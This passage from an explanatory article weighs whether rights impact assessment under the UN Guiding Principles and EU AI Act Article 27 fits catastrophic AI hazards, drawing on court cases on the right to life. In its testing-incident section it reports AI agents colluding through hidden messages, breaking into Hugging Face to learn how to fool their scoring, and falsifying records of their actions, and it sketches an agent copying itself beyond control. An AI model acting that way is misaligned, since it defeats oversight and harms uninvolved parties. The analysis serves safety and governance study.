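# Rights impact assessment and catastrophic AI hazards

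## What a rights impact assessment records, and what a catastrophic hazard is

A rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a project or system may harm human or fundamental rights. Organisations usually carry one out before they begin the project or switch on the system, and update it as conditions change. The practice developed around mines, factories and supply chains, and European Union law now includes a version for artificial intelligence (AI). AI also raises the concern that it could contribute to mass death or lasting damage to whole societies, for instance by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping human control. Specialists disagree about whether a rights impact assessment can describe such hazards.

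### The UN Guiding Principles

Most current practice goes back to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, drew up these 31 principles after six years of research and consultation, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies and others, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The principles create no new legal obligations, but in its interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN human rights office treats them as the global standard of practice for states and businesses.

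Impact assessment is one of the companies' responsibilities. A company should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means assessing its actual and potential effects on rights, acting on what it finds, tracking whether its response works, and reporting on it. According to the commentary to Principle 18, the purpose of the assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of ...". Typically the assessor examines the state of human rights in the place before the activity starts, identifies whom the activity may affect, lists the relevant rights, and projects how the activity could harm those people. The assessor should consult them directly or, where that is impossible, consult independent experts and human rights defenders. The company repeats the assessment before major decisions, when conditions around it change, and at intervals in between.

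In the United Nations guide, an "adverse human rights impact" occurs when an action removes or reduces an individual's ability to enjoy their rights. A company can cause an impact itself, as when a factory's effluent pollutes a community's drinking water. It can contribute to an impact that someone else causes, as when an internet company hands user data to a government that uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. Or its products may be linked to an impact through a business partner, without the company contributing to the harm. In the guide's example, a clothing retailer's supplier passes embroidery work to children at home, in breach of its contract.

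Companies judge how severe an impact is by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character", which later writing usually calls reversibility. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how many people it affects, which under the guide includes those it will affect later, for instance through the delayed effects of pollution. Reversibility is whether anyone can return the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before, and money counts only so far as it can do that. An impact that is extreme on any one of these is severe. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses the same three ideas.

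The guide makes severity the predominant factor in assessing human rights risks, whereas conventional risk assessment weighs an event's consequences together with its likelihood. Probability may still help a company decide, in some circumstances, which potential impacts to deal with first. The guide also rules out the kind of offsetting that companies practise with carbon emissions, so a benefit to rights in one area does not cancel a failure to respect them in another.

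### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, made the practice a legal duty for some users of AI. Article 27 requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment". *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the roots of this requirement to the older human rights assessments. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, not on the company that built it.

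The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in critical infrastructure. It also requires an assessment from any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is the area on the list where one failure could most easily affect a whole city. The law firm Freshfields explains it as safety components in the running of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

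The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one made by the provider. It must update the information when any element changes. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, on a template that the European Commission's AI Office must supply. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint on involving affected people in these assessments, reported that no template yet existed as deployers prepared for the original deadline of August 2026.

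The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that deadline along with the rest of the rules in Article 27's block. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all running late. For high-risk systems already on the market by then, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As of December 2026, no deployer is legally required to carry out the assessment yet.

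The amendment kept the contents of the rights impact assessment the same and changed only how it relates to a data protection impact assessment, the separate study that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. A deployer that has already done that study may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the rights impact assessment.

### Example A: a system that decides welfare eligibility

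Suppose a city welfare office buys an AI system to help decide who is eligible for income support. The system compares each application with past cases and marks some as probably ineligible. A caseworker then confirms or overrules each mark. The office is invented, but public benefits are a real area of AI use. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) lists them among the areas in which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI. The office could fill in the six fields of Article 27 as follows.

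| What the deployer must describe | Entry for the welfare office |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose | First screening of income support applications, before a caseworker decides |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years; about 20,000 applications a year |
| (c) The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that context | Applicants and their dependants, in particular applicants born abroad, disabled applicants and single parents |
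| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, given the provider's information about the system | Wrongful refusal of support; more frequent wrongful refusal for some groups; refusal without a reason that the applicant can contest |
| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | A trained caseworker reviews every mark and can overrule it |
| (f) Measures if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Emergency payments, an appeal within two weeks, a named manager who can suspend the system |

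This description has three units. The first is an affected person, someone whose rights the system may harm, whom the office lists by group. The second is a use or decision that affects that person, here the screening of an application and the refusal that may follow. The third is an infringement, which is a harm to or unjustified restriction of a right that the person holds. Here that could be the right to social assistance, non-discrimination or an effective remedy, all of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Fields (a) and (b) cover the use, (c) the people and (d) the harm to them. The last two fields depend on the others, because a caseworker needs a decision to oversee and a complaints procedure needs people who know they have grounds to complain.

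Once the units are set, the office can look for problems before they occur. Suppose it runs the system on last year's applications from 20,000 people and finds 400 wrongful refusals that the caseworkers would not have caught. Of these, 250 fall on the 4,000 applicants born abroad and 150 on the other 16,000, which are rates of about 6.3% and 0.9%. The office might then find that the system treats gaps in a domestic employment record as a warning sign, although recent immigrants have such gaps for innocent reasons. Recital 9 of the European Union amendment describes a similar problem, in which biased eligibility tools for permits and licences can prevent certain groups from reaching public services.

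Severity follows from the same entries. The scale is serious, because a family without income for two months may lose its home. The scope is 400 households a year. The harm is only partly reversible, because the office can pay the missing money later but this does not return a lost home, and under the UN definition compensation counts only to the extent that it restores what people had. So the office has reason to spend more on emergency payments than on the appeal procedure. It could also decide against using the system. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, states that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy rather than justify it afterwards.

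Infringement is the least settled of the three units. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, regard field (d) as the crucial one and say that an assessor can either ask whether a given use would break a legal obligation, which addresses fundamental rights only indirectly, or assess the damage to the rights themselves. There is a similar dispute about the UN principles. *Any Act Any Harm To Anyone*, an article on the meaning of "human rights impacts", criticises a common reading that equates an impact with a legal violation. The UN guide's definition is wider, since an action can reduce a person's ability to enjoy a right without breaking any law. Both readings concern a right that somebody holds. The holder is usually an individual, but according to the guide, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples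 also recognises rights that a people holds collectively.

### Hazard, harm, probability and tail risk

Risk analysts start with a hazard, which is a possible source of harm. The water behind a dam is a hazard to the town below it, even if the dam never breaks. Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as people in the town drowning. Probability is how likely the hazard is to cause the harm over a stated period, such as a year or the lifetime of the dam. Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the probability of a harm with its size.

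The simplest way to combine probability and loss is to multiply them. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and losses L₁, L₂ and so on, the expected loss is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …, which is the average loss over a very long run. Very different hazards can have the same expected loss. Suppose an industrial process kills about ten people every year, while a laboratory kills nobody in almost every year but has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year. After fifty years, inspectors can study about 500 deaths from the process, but there is about a 99.95% chance that the laboratory will have no deaths on record.

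The laboratory presents a tail risk, which is a very unlikely outcome with very large losses. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where such outcomes lie in the thin end far from the middle. The laboratory would probably have a clean record whether the chance of disaster were one in 100,000 or one in ten million, so assessors have to estimate that chance from something other than experience.

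A catastrophic hazard is a possible source of mass death or lasting damage to whole societies, whatever its probability. "Catastrophic" describes how bad the harm would be, while "tail risk" also implies that it is unlikely. Not everyone who worries about AI catastrophes thinks they are improbable.

### Examples B and C

In example B, a company offers a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and is built into many products. Millions of people use it for office work, study and programming. A small group that wants to kill large numbers of people also uses it, and the model helps the group overcome obstacles that would otherwise have stopped it. The group gains weapons uplift, which is the extra ability an AI model gives someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction.

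Measuring uplift requires comparing what the group can do with the model to what it could have done with books, search engines and its own skills. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty such groups make an attempt each year, and that the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds then rises from about 0.2% to about 0.6%. If an attack did succeed, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that it would have succeeded without the model. The victims would be whoever was within reach of the weapon, and with a contagious agent that could include people on other continents who have never used the model or heard of the company.

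Example C has no malicious user. A developer runs a new AI system as an agent, which carries out long tasks on its own, and gives it wide access to the company's computers. The system gains access that nobody meant to give it, copies itself to machines outside the company, and keeps pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend. The developer notices too late to shut it down. This is called loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may happen before the developer has sold the system to any customer.

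In example C, the hazard is loss of control, and the harm depends on what the system does afterwards. The harm could be little more than an expensive clean-up. The system could also sabotage services people depend on or, in the worst case, permanently take power away from humans, which could lead to mass death. In that case, nearly everyone alive is exposed, and people born later would live with the consequences. There are no records comparable to last year's welfare applications from which to estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

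Article 27 would not oblige anyone to assess either case. It binds deployers of listed uses, and separate provisions of the AI Act cover developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The question is more about how an assessment would describe these cases than about current legal duty. Assessors could try the "what-if" analysis that Ferrigno and colleagues recommend, which works down from broad scenarios to particular ones, for example from AI in law enforcement to facial recognition, predictive policing or the evaluation of evidence. Ferrigno and colleagues add that the broad scenarios for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks include all those for high-risk systems, as well as additional ones.

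An assessor working on example B or C would have to name the affected persons, the use or decision that affects them, and the right that it infringes. The assessor could enter "everyone", "any use of the model" and "the right to life". The dispute is over whether a developer or a regulator could learn from entries like these, or more careful ones, what the danger is and what to do about it, as they can from the entries for the welfare office.

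## The case that these units do not fit catastrophic hazards

The developers in examples B and C are not required to fill in the six fields of Article 27, but could do so voluntarily. The case against using the method for catastrophic hazards is that even careful developers would learn little from it. Honest entries might look like this.

| What the deployer must describe | Example B: weapons uplift | Example C: loss of control |
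|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes, in line with the intended purpose | Help with office work, study and programming | Long software tasks on the company's own computers |
| (b) Period and frequency | Continuous; millions of conversations a day | Continuous during the trial |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Anyone within reach of a weapon; with a contagious agent, everyone | Everyone alive, and perhaps people born later |
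| (d) Specific risks of harm | Death or injury in an attack that the model made easier | Anything from an expensive clean-up to mass death |
| (e) Human oversight | Staff review conversations that a filter has marked | Engineers watch the agent and can stop it |
| (f) Measures if the harm occurs | Close the accounts, warn the authorities, support the health services | Shut the system down, if anyone still can |

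The entries in (a) are accurate but leave out the danger. The welfare office can trace how an application ends in a wrongful refusal, because refusing some applications is part of its process. But a developer's description of office work, study and programming does not cover what the group in example B is doing. The figures in (b) have the same weakness. The welfare office can multiply 20,000 applications a year by an error rate to predict the number of wrongful refusals. In example B, however, the model raises the chance of a successful attack by the same amount whether it has five million other users or fifty million.

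A list of affected groups is useful because it lets an assessor compare them with other people. The welfare office could compare applicants born abroad with the rest and look for the cause of the difference. An entry of "everyone" allows no such comparison. A more careful assessor could point out that a contagious disease would kill more old people and more people who live far from a hospital. A health ministry could use that to plan its response, but the developer could do much less with it, since the safeguards against helping the attackers would be the same whoever the victims were. The law's wording is also a difficulty, because in the AI Act Service Desk's text, (c) covers people "likely to be affected" and (d) covers harms "likely to have an impact" on them. An assessor who took "likely" literally would leave out an attack with a yearly chance of 0.6%.

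A refusal of income support concerns one named applicant, who can appeal. Nobody in example B or C makes a comparable decision about a victim. In example B, the developer decides to release a model and a group of strangers decides to attack. The UN principles cover companies that contribute to harm by others, such as an internet company that hands user data to a repressive government, but that company knows who is asking and whose data it is handing over. The developer in example B does not know which of its users belong to the group. In example C, the harm comes from what the system does after people have stopped directing it, so the hazard is the failure of the controls listed in (e).

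The infringement in (d) exists only if the attack or the escape happens. This is a weak objection on its own, because every assessment made in advance describes harm that has not happened yet. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025), a study of EU data protection law, separates the terms by time. People judge a risk to a right beforehand, whereas "infringement" and "damage" describe what has already gone wrong. A risk can therefore exist without any harm. The more serious problem is getting evidence in advance. The welfare office could count wrongful refusals in a trial run before it had refused anyone. The developer in example B can test how much the model helps with parts of the work, but this measures only the model's abilities. To estimate the risk to the right to life, the developer still has to guess how many such groups exist and how competent they are.

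Article 27 has no field for consultation, but the UN principles call for it. The welfare office would gain a lot from it, because applicants born abroad know why their employment records have gaps. The developer cannot consult the future victims of an attack, because nobody can identify them, and they would know no more about the danger than other people do. It would have to consult independent experts instead, as the principles allow, in this case specialists in weapons and public health. The measures in (f) have a similar problem, because complaints and emergency payments require a living claimant and an organisation that can still pay.

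### A break-in during testing

An assessment tied to use can also come too late. Article 27 requires deployers to do the assessment before they first use a system, so it does not cover what happens while a developer trains and tests the system.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test measured how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and each agent worked in its own isolated environment. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for software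 packages, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the test as routine. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents reached the internet, used login credentials already exposed there, and got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The main model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

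Under a rule like Article 27, OpenAI would have had no reason to assess the prototype beforehand, because it had no plan to deploy it. If it had filled in the fields anyway, it would have listed an internal security test as the process, some days in July as the period, and at most a few staff as the affected people under (c). It would not have listed Hugging Face or the owners of the exposed credentials, because the agents were supposed to have no route to the open internet. The assessment would have described the test as OpenAI designed it, but the harm came from a failure of that design.

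Frequent updates to the assessment might have helped. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving each other messages and had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm during a similar test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Article 27 requires deployers to revise the fields whenever something changes, and an assessor with the same duty here would have had good reason to do so. Attention to hazards was not enough either, since OpenAI had built its network controls to prevent this kind of access. The incident was not a catastrophe, and the company and account holders it affected could be identified afterwards. It is strong evidence that danger can arise before deployment, but it does little to support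 the other objections.

### Harm to a person and harm to a society

Some scholars trace the problem to the law's focus on individuals. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right, and distinguishes harms by whose interest suffers. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop an innocent man of colour, he suffers individual harm. All such harms to people of colour add up to collective harm. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares. In this example, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha's other examples of societal harm are the manipulation of voters, which damages democracy, and opaque decisions by public officials, which weaken the rule of law.

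Smuha argues that individual rights protect such interests badly. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. People can also consent to a practice that benefits them but harms others.

These problems apply unevenly to catastrophe. A mass killing is collective harm in Smuha's sense because it is a sum of individual deaths, but each death would be serious enough for a family to pursue. The consent problem does apply to example B, because millions of users accept the developer's terms for convenience while the people a weapon might harm have not agreed to anything. Societal harm fits example C best. If people permanently lost control of their institutions to an AI system, they would lose something that none of them had held alone, even if nobody died.

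Smuha argues for keeping impact assessment but widening the unit of harm. The article uses environmental law as a model and recommends mandatory assessments on which the public can comment, independent monitoring, and rights to information and access to courts that do not depend on proof of individual harm.

### A risk to a right

A related dispute comes from data protection law. When the EU was drafting its current privacy rules, it proposed that organisations assess "risks to the rights and freedoms" of the people whose data they process. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016), in *A risk to a right?*, warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both unpredictably, and asked whether the new assessments might themselves endanger privacy. According to the description of *A Risk for a Right?*, the research project behind the article, courts have traditionally dealt with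 rights, and the management of organisations with risks.

The two settings call for different kinds of judgement. A court typically hears a particular person after the event and decides whether someone has violated that person's right. A risk manager looks ahead at many possible events, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and reduces the total expected harm as far as the budget allows. The welfare office's 400 wrongful refusals are 2% of its applications, which a risk manager might accept. To a court, each of the 400 applicants was entitled to support, and the low error rate is no defence. A risk manager can assess a catastrophic hazard in advance, but a court may never rule on it, because nobody has suffered the harm before the event and courts may not survive the worst events.

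Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think the same puzzle can be solved. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and applies this definition to such things as human dignity and a fair trial. On their reading, legislators first weigh the potential harm to rights against the purpose of a system, and then weigh the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on companies and authorities. This explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues would put severity first when measuring risk. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method classify their systems too low.

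This works well for the welfare office, because an assessor can weigh its aim of faster decisions against the harm of wrongful refusals. It works less well for examples B and C, where the danger lies outside the developer's purposes. Still, the 2016 warning has not stopped the practice. Kloza and colleagues report that two Belgian airports received fines in 2022 for inadequate data protection assessments. They also find that people frequently confuse a risk to rights with an organisation's own risk of breaking the law, so the old worry had some basis.

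### Starting from the hazard

Safety engineers in aviation or the nuclear industry instead start by asking which disasters could happen and how the system could cause them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews these engineers' techniques for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and selects those that can deal with rare events of great consequence. In the fishbone method, the analyst starts from a disaster and repeatedly asks how it might occur. In a bow tie analysis, the analyst draws the dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the controls that could prevent it on one side, and its consequences and the controls that could limit them on the other. In example B, the dangerous event would be the group obtaining the help it needs. The causes would include ways to get past the model's refusals,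 and the controls that limit the consequences would include the detection of outbreaks and spare hospital capacity.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits example C because it treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that will lead to losses if the conditions around it are at their worst. In example C, one hazard is that the agent can reach computers from which nobody can remove it. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint on the system. One constraint in the same paper is that safeguards and oversight must always be adequate for the model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

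The analyst next draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, then uses it to work out how each act of control could be unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists failing to act when necessary, acting when unnecessary, and acting at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. The analyst then writes "loss scenarios", which explain why each of these might happen.

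Suppose an alarm sounds when the agent in example C sends an unusual amount of data out of the company, and an engineer must then cut off its access within thirty minutes. If the agent needs only ten minutes to copy itself, the company loses control even though the alarm works and the engineer cuts off access after twenty minutes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* stresses that losses can occur in this way with every component working properly, and identifies the difference in speed between people and AI as a particular difficulty. An analyst can find this flaw, and a fix such as making the agent's access lapse every five minutes unless an engineer renews it, without naming a victim.

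Analysts can also do this work earlier. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks both before training a model and before releasing it, and cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed. Some rights scholars have made similar proposals. Ferrigno and colleagues propose replacing fixed categories of use with scenarios in which several factors interact, using a model adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for climate science.

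Hazard analysis also has limits. Koessler and Schuett state that the techniques they review will not be sufficient for catastrophic AI risks, and that companies also need to test their models for dangerous capabilities. An analyst has to think of a hazard before tracing its causes. STPA does not produce a probability or determine who would bear the losses or what they could claim. However, an analyst could include rights violations in the list of losses at the start, so hazard analysis and rights impact assessment are not strict alternatives.

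### Pollution, disinformation and catastrophe

Several of these difficulties also arise with ordinary harms. Air pollution reaches everyone in a city, nobody decides which residents will fall ill, and a patient can rarely prove which source of pollution was responsible. Disinformation causes harm through the third parties who spread it. Cities add sensors and algorithms one project at a time, as *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* describes, and an assessor who looks at each project alone can miss their combined effect on privacy and discrimination. *Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, makes a similar point about the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems, which it places outside the model of risk in EU rules.

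Even the features that sound most catastrophic also occur in other kinds of harm. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) identify systemic risk by its scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of harms to individuals, possible irreversibility, and effects that cascade through connected systems. They apply these criteria to large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models and environmental damage, and criticise the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models.

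So anyone who rejects rights impact assessment for example B because the victims are scattered and unknown would also have to reject it for air pollution, yet the UN guide expressly counts people whom pollution will harm later. The gap before deployment also affects other harms, since training a model on people's data can infringe their privacy before anyone uses the model. Legislators could address both cases by requiring the assessment earlier.

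Unlike other hazards, a catastrophic one harms either a great many people at once or nobody. Pollution resembles the industrial process in the earlier example, which kills about ten people every year. The assessor cannot name next year's victims but can be almost certain that there will be some. A rare catastrophe is more like the laboratory with the same expected loss, where the assessor can be almost certain that nobody will die next year. Whether the risk alone would wrong anyone is a separate ethical question, but if an infringement requires actual harm, the most likely number of infringements next year is zero.

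For the same reason, experience corrects an assessment of pollution much better than an assessment of catastrophe. In example B, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 98% without the model and 94% with it, so the developer could hardly tell from a decade without one whether its safeguards worked. Near misses, when they happen, are more informative. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

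Remedies also fail more completely. When a factory's pollution kills people, a court cannot bring them back, but it can still order the factory to stop polluting and to compensate their families. After the worst versions of example C, there might be no court or government able to do either. This is true only at the extreme, because an attack that killed ten thousand people would leave most of the world's courts working.

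In a loss of control, the source of the danger may interfere with the people watching it. Smoke from a factory does not alter the instruments that measure it, although the factory's managers may. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt describes them as tests that were easy to notice. A developer who writes "engineers watch the agent" in field (e) would need to find out whether the agent can change what the engineers see.

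## The case that human rights law already covers catastrophes

The trouble with an entry such as "everyone" may lie in the form rather than in human rights, since legislators wrote the fields of Article 27 for systems like the welfare office's. The right to life is much older, and it still applies when a danger threatens millions of people at once. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, treats existing human rights standards as the starting point for governing AI, even where the worry is human survival. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

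### General Comment 36

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes "general comments" on how it interprets each article. These comments carry weight with courts but do not bind states. The committee's *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, dates from 2018.

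Under paragraph 7, states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations", and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Failing to protect people can therefore itself be a breach, which answers the objection that examples B and C contain no infringement until disaster strikes. Paragraph 18 extends the duty to threats from private persons and companies. Paragraph 21 limits the duty to reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately. Paragraph 22 covers companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad, which matters in example B, where the victims could be on another continent.

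Several passages deal with catastrophe directly. In paragraph 66, the Committee states that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must take all necessary measures to stop such weapons from spreading, including to non-state groups, and must guard against their accidental use. This comes close to example B, and it doesn't require anyone to name a victim or an attacker. A group that builds a weapon with advice from a language model has still acquired one, even if a government objects that the paragraph is about weapons and materials, not advice.

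Under paragraph 65, states must consider the right to life when they study or develop a weapon, not only when they use it. The Committee adds that nobody should develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it has been shown that their use would comply with the law. This would close the gap before deployment, but only for weapons, and the agent in example C is a general tool for software work. Paragraph 26 may fit the agent better, because there the Committee asks states to prepare, where necessary, for disasters that include radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks on essential services.

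Paragraph 62 lists environmental damage and climate change among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations. It calls for environmental impact assessments and for "the precautionary approach", which means acting against a serious danger before scientists are certain about it.

The UN Human Rights Committee had already counted nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life in *CCPR General Comment No. 14* in 1984, and it worried about their use by mistake as well as in war. Still, the passages on catastrophe are brief. When Committee members debated the paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, the chair reminded them that their subject was the right to life and that they could not address every possible link to it. The Committee also still focuses on individual victims. Under paragraph 30, on deportation, the risk to life must be personal,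 and general conditions in the receiving country count only in the most extreme cases.

### From one family to 2.9 million residents

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and its judgments bind them. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life, and over the past three decades the Court has widened the group of people whom a state must protect under it.

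The argument starts narrowly, with the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher, Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He followed and photographed the boy and adopted his name. The school told the police in spring 1987, and over the following months somebody repeatedly vandalised the family's home. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

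The Court held that police violate Article 2 if they know, or ought to know, that a criminal poses a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identifiable people and fail to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The judges wanted to avoid placing an impossible burden on the police, since human conduct is unpredictable and resources are limited. They found no violation, because at no point should the police have known that the family's lives were in such danger. According to the family, Paget-Lewis had told education officials that he would "do a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting in an English town. The Court thought that, if he said it, he more likely had the deputy headmaster in mind than the family, so even a threat of massacre did not help their case.

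Under that test, nobody could complain about example B in advance. Six years later, however, the Court ruled on a danger that was not directed at any particular person. The *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a rubbish tip above a slum in Istanbul. In May 1991, experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion and that the nearest homes were fifty metres away. Three of the councils responsible applied to have the report set aside. In April 1993 the methane exploded, refuse buried the homes below, and 39 people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. The Court found a violation of Article 2, which requires states to regulate activities that are dangerous by nature. The finding did not depend on the experts having predicted which families would die.

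In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the same duty to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly threatened the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus. The authorities did not repair a damaged protective dam or set up the observation posts that specialists had requested. In July 2000 mudslides hit the town without official warning and killed at least eight people. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life through failures in planning and emergency relief. The Court allows states more discretion in natural disasters than in dangerous human activities, and AI would fall under the stricter standard for human activities. Voeneky (2018) argues in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* that people are fully responsible for damage from risks they create through science and technology.

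The more people a danger affects, the harder it is to decide who may bring a case. The Convention does not allow people to sue on behalf of the general public, and climate change affects everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The Court required individuals to show that climate change affected them with high intensity and that they had a pressing need for protection, which none of the four women did. It allowed the association to sue because its purpose was to defend its members against climate change and it could represent them. The association won under the right to private and family life, and the Court did not decide whether the right to life applied.

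### The Land of Fires

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is the most useful of these judgments for AI. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the countryside around Naples and Caserta, an area Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. The government eventually listed 90 affected municipalities, with about 2.9 million inhabitants. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least 1988. An informer described it to parliament in 1997, but the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. Studies from 2004 onwards found more cancer deaths in the area but did not prove the cause.

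Italy argued that nobody had scientifically shown that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, but the Court did not require such proof. It accepted that the risk was "real" because it was serious, genuine and ascertainable, and "imminent" because the applicants had lived for many years amid pollution they could not avoid. Italy had to protect them even though the effects on each person were uncertain, because its duty included finding out how great the risk was. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate a danger and then rely on its own ignorance. The judges also noted that the US Navy, despite having little information, had issued precautions to its staff in the area in 2011.

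The Court found a violation of Article 2 and gave Italy two years to set up a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. ECHR Blog (2025) describes the ruling as the Court's first finding that large-scale pollution violated the right to life. Heri (2025), on the blog Strasbourg Observers, highlights the judges' focus on risk in assessing causation.

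The judgment also brings the police cases and the industrial ones closer together. In *Osman* the danger came from a criminal, and the Court required an identified victim. In *Öneryıldız* the victims were whoever lived nearby, but public authorities ran the tip. The polluters in Campania were largely criminals acting outside any system of regulation, and the Court still protected a whole population. This helps with example B, where the attackers would also be criminals.

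But the Court still limited who could complain. It turned away applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in an affected area. It also turned away the associations, because it confined the rule from the Swiss case to climate change. The affected population could therefore be very large, but it had to be geographically limited.

### From pollution to AI

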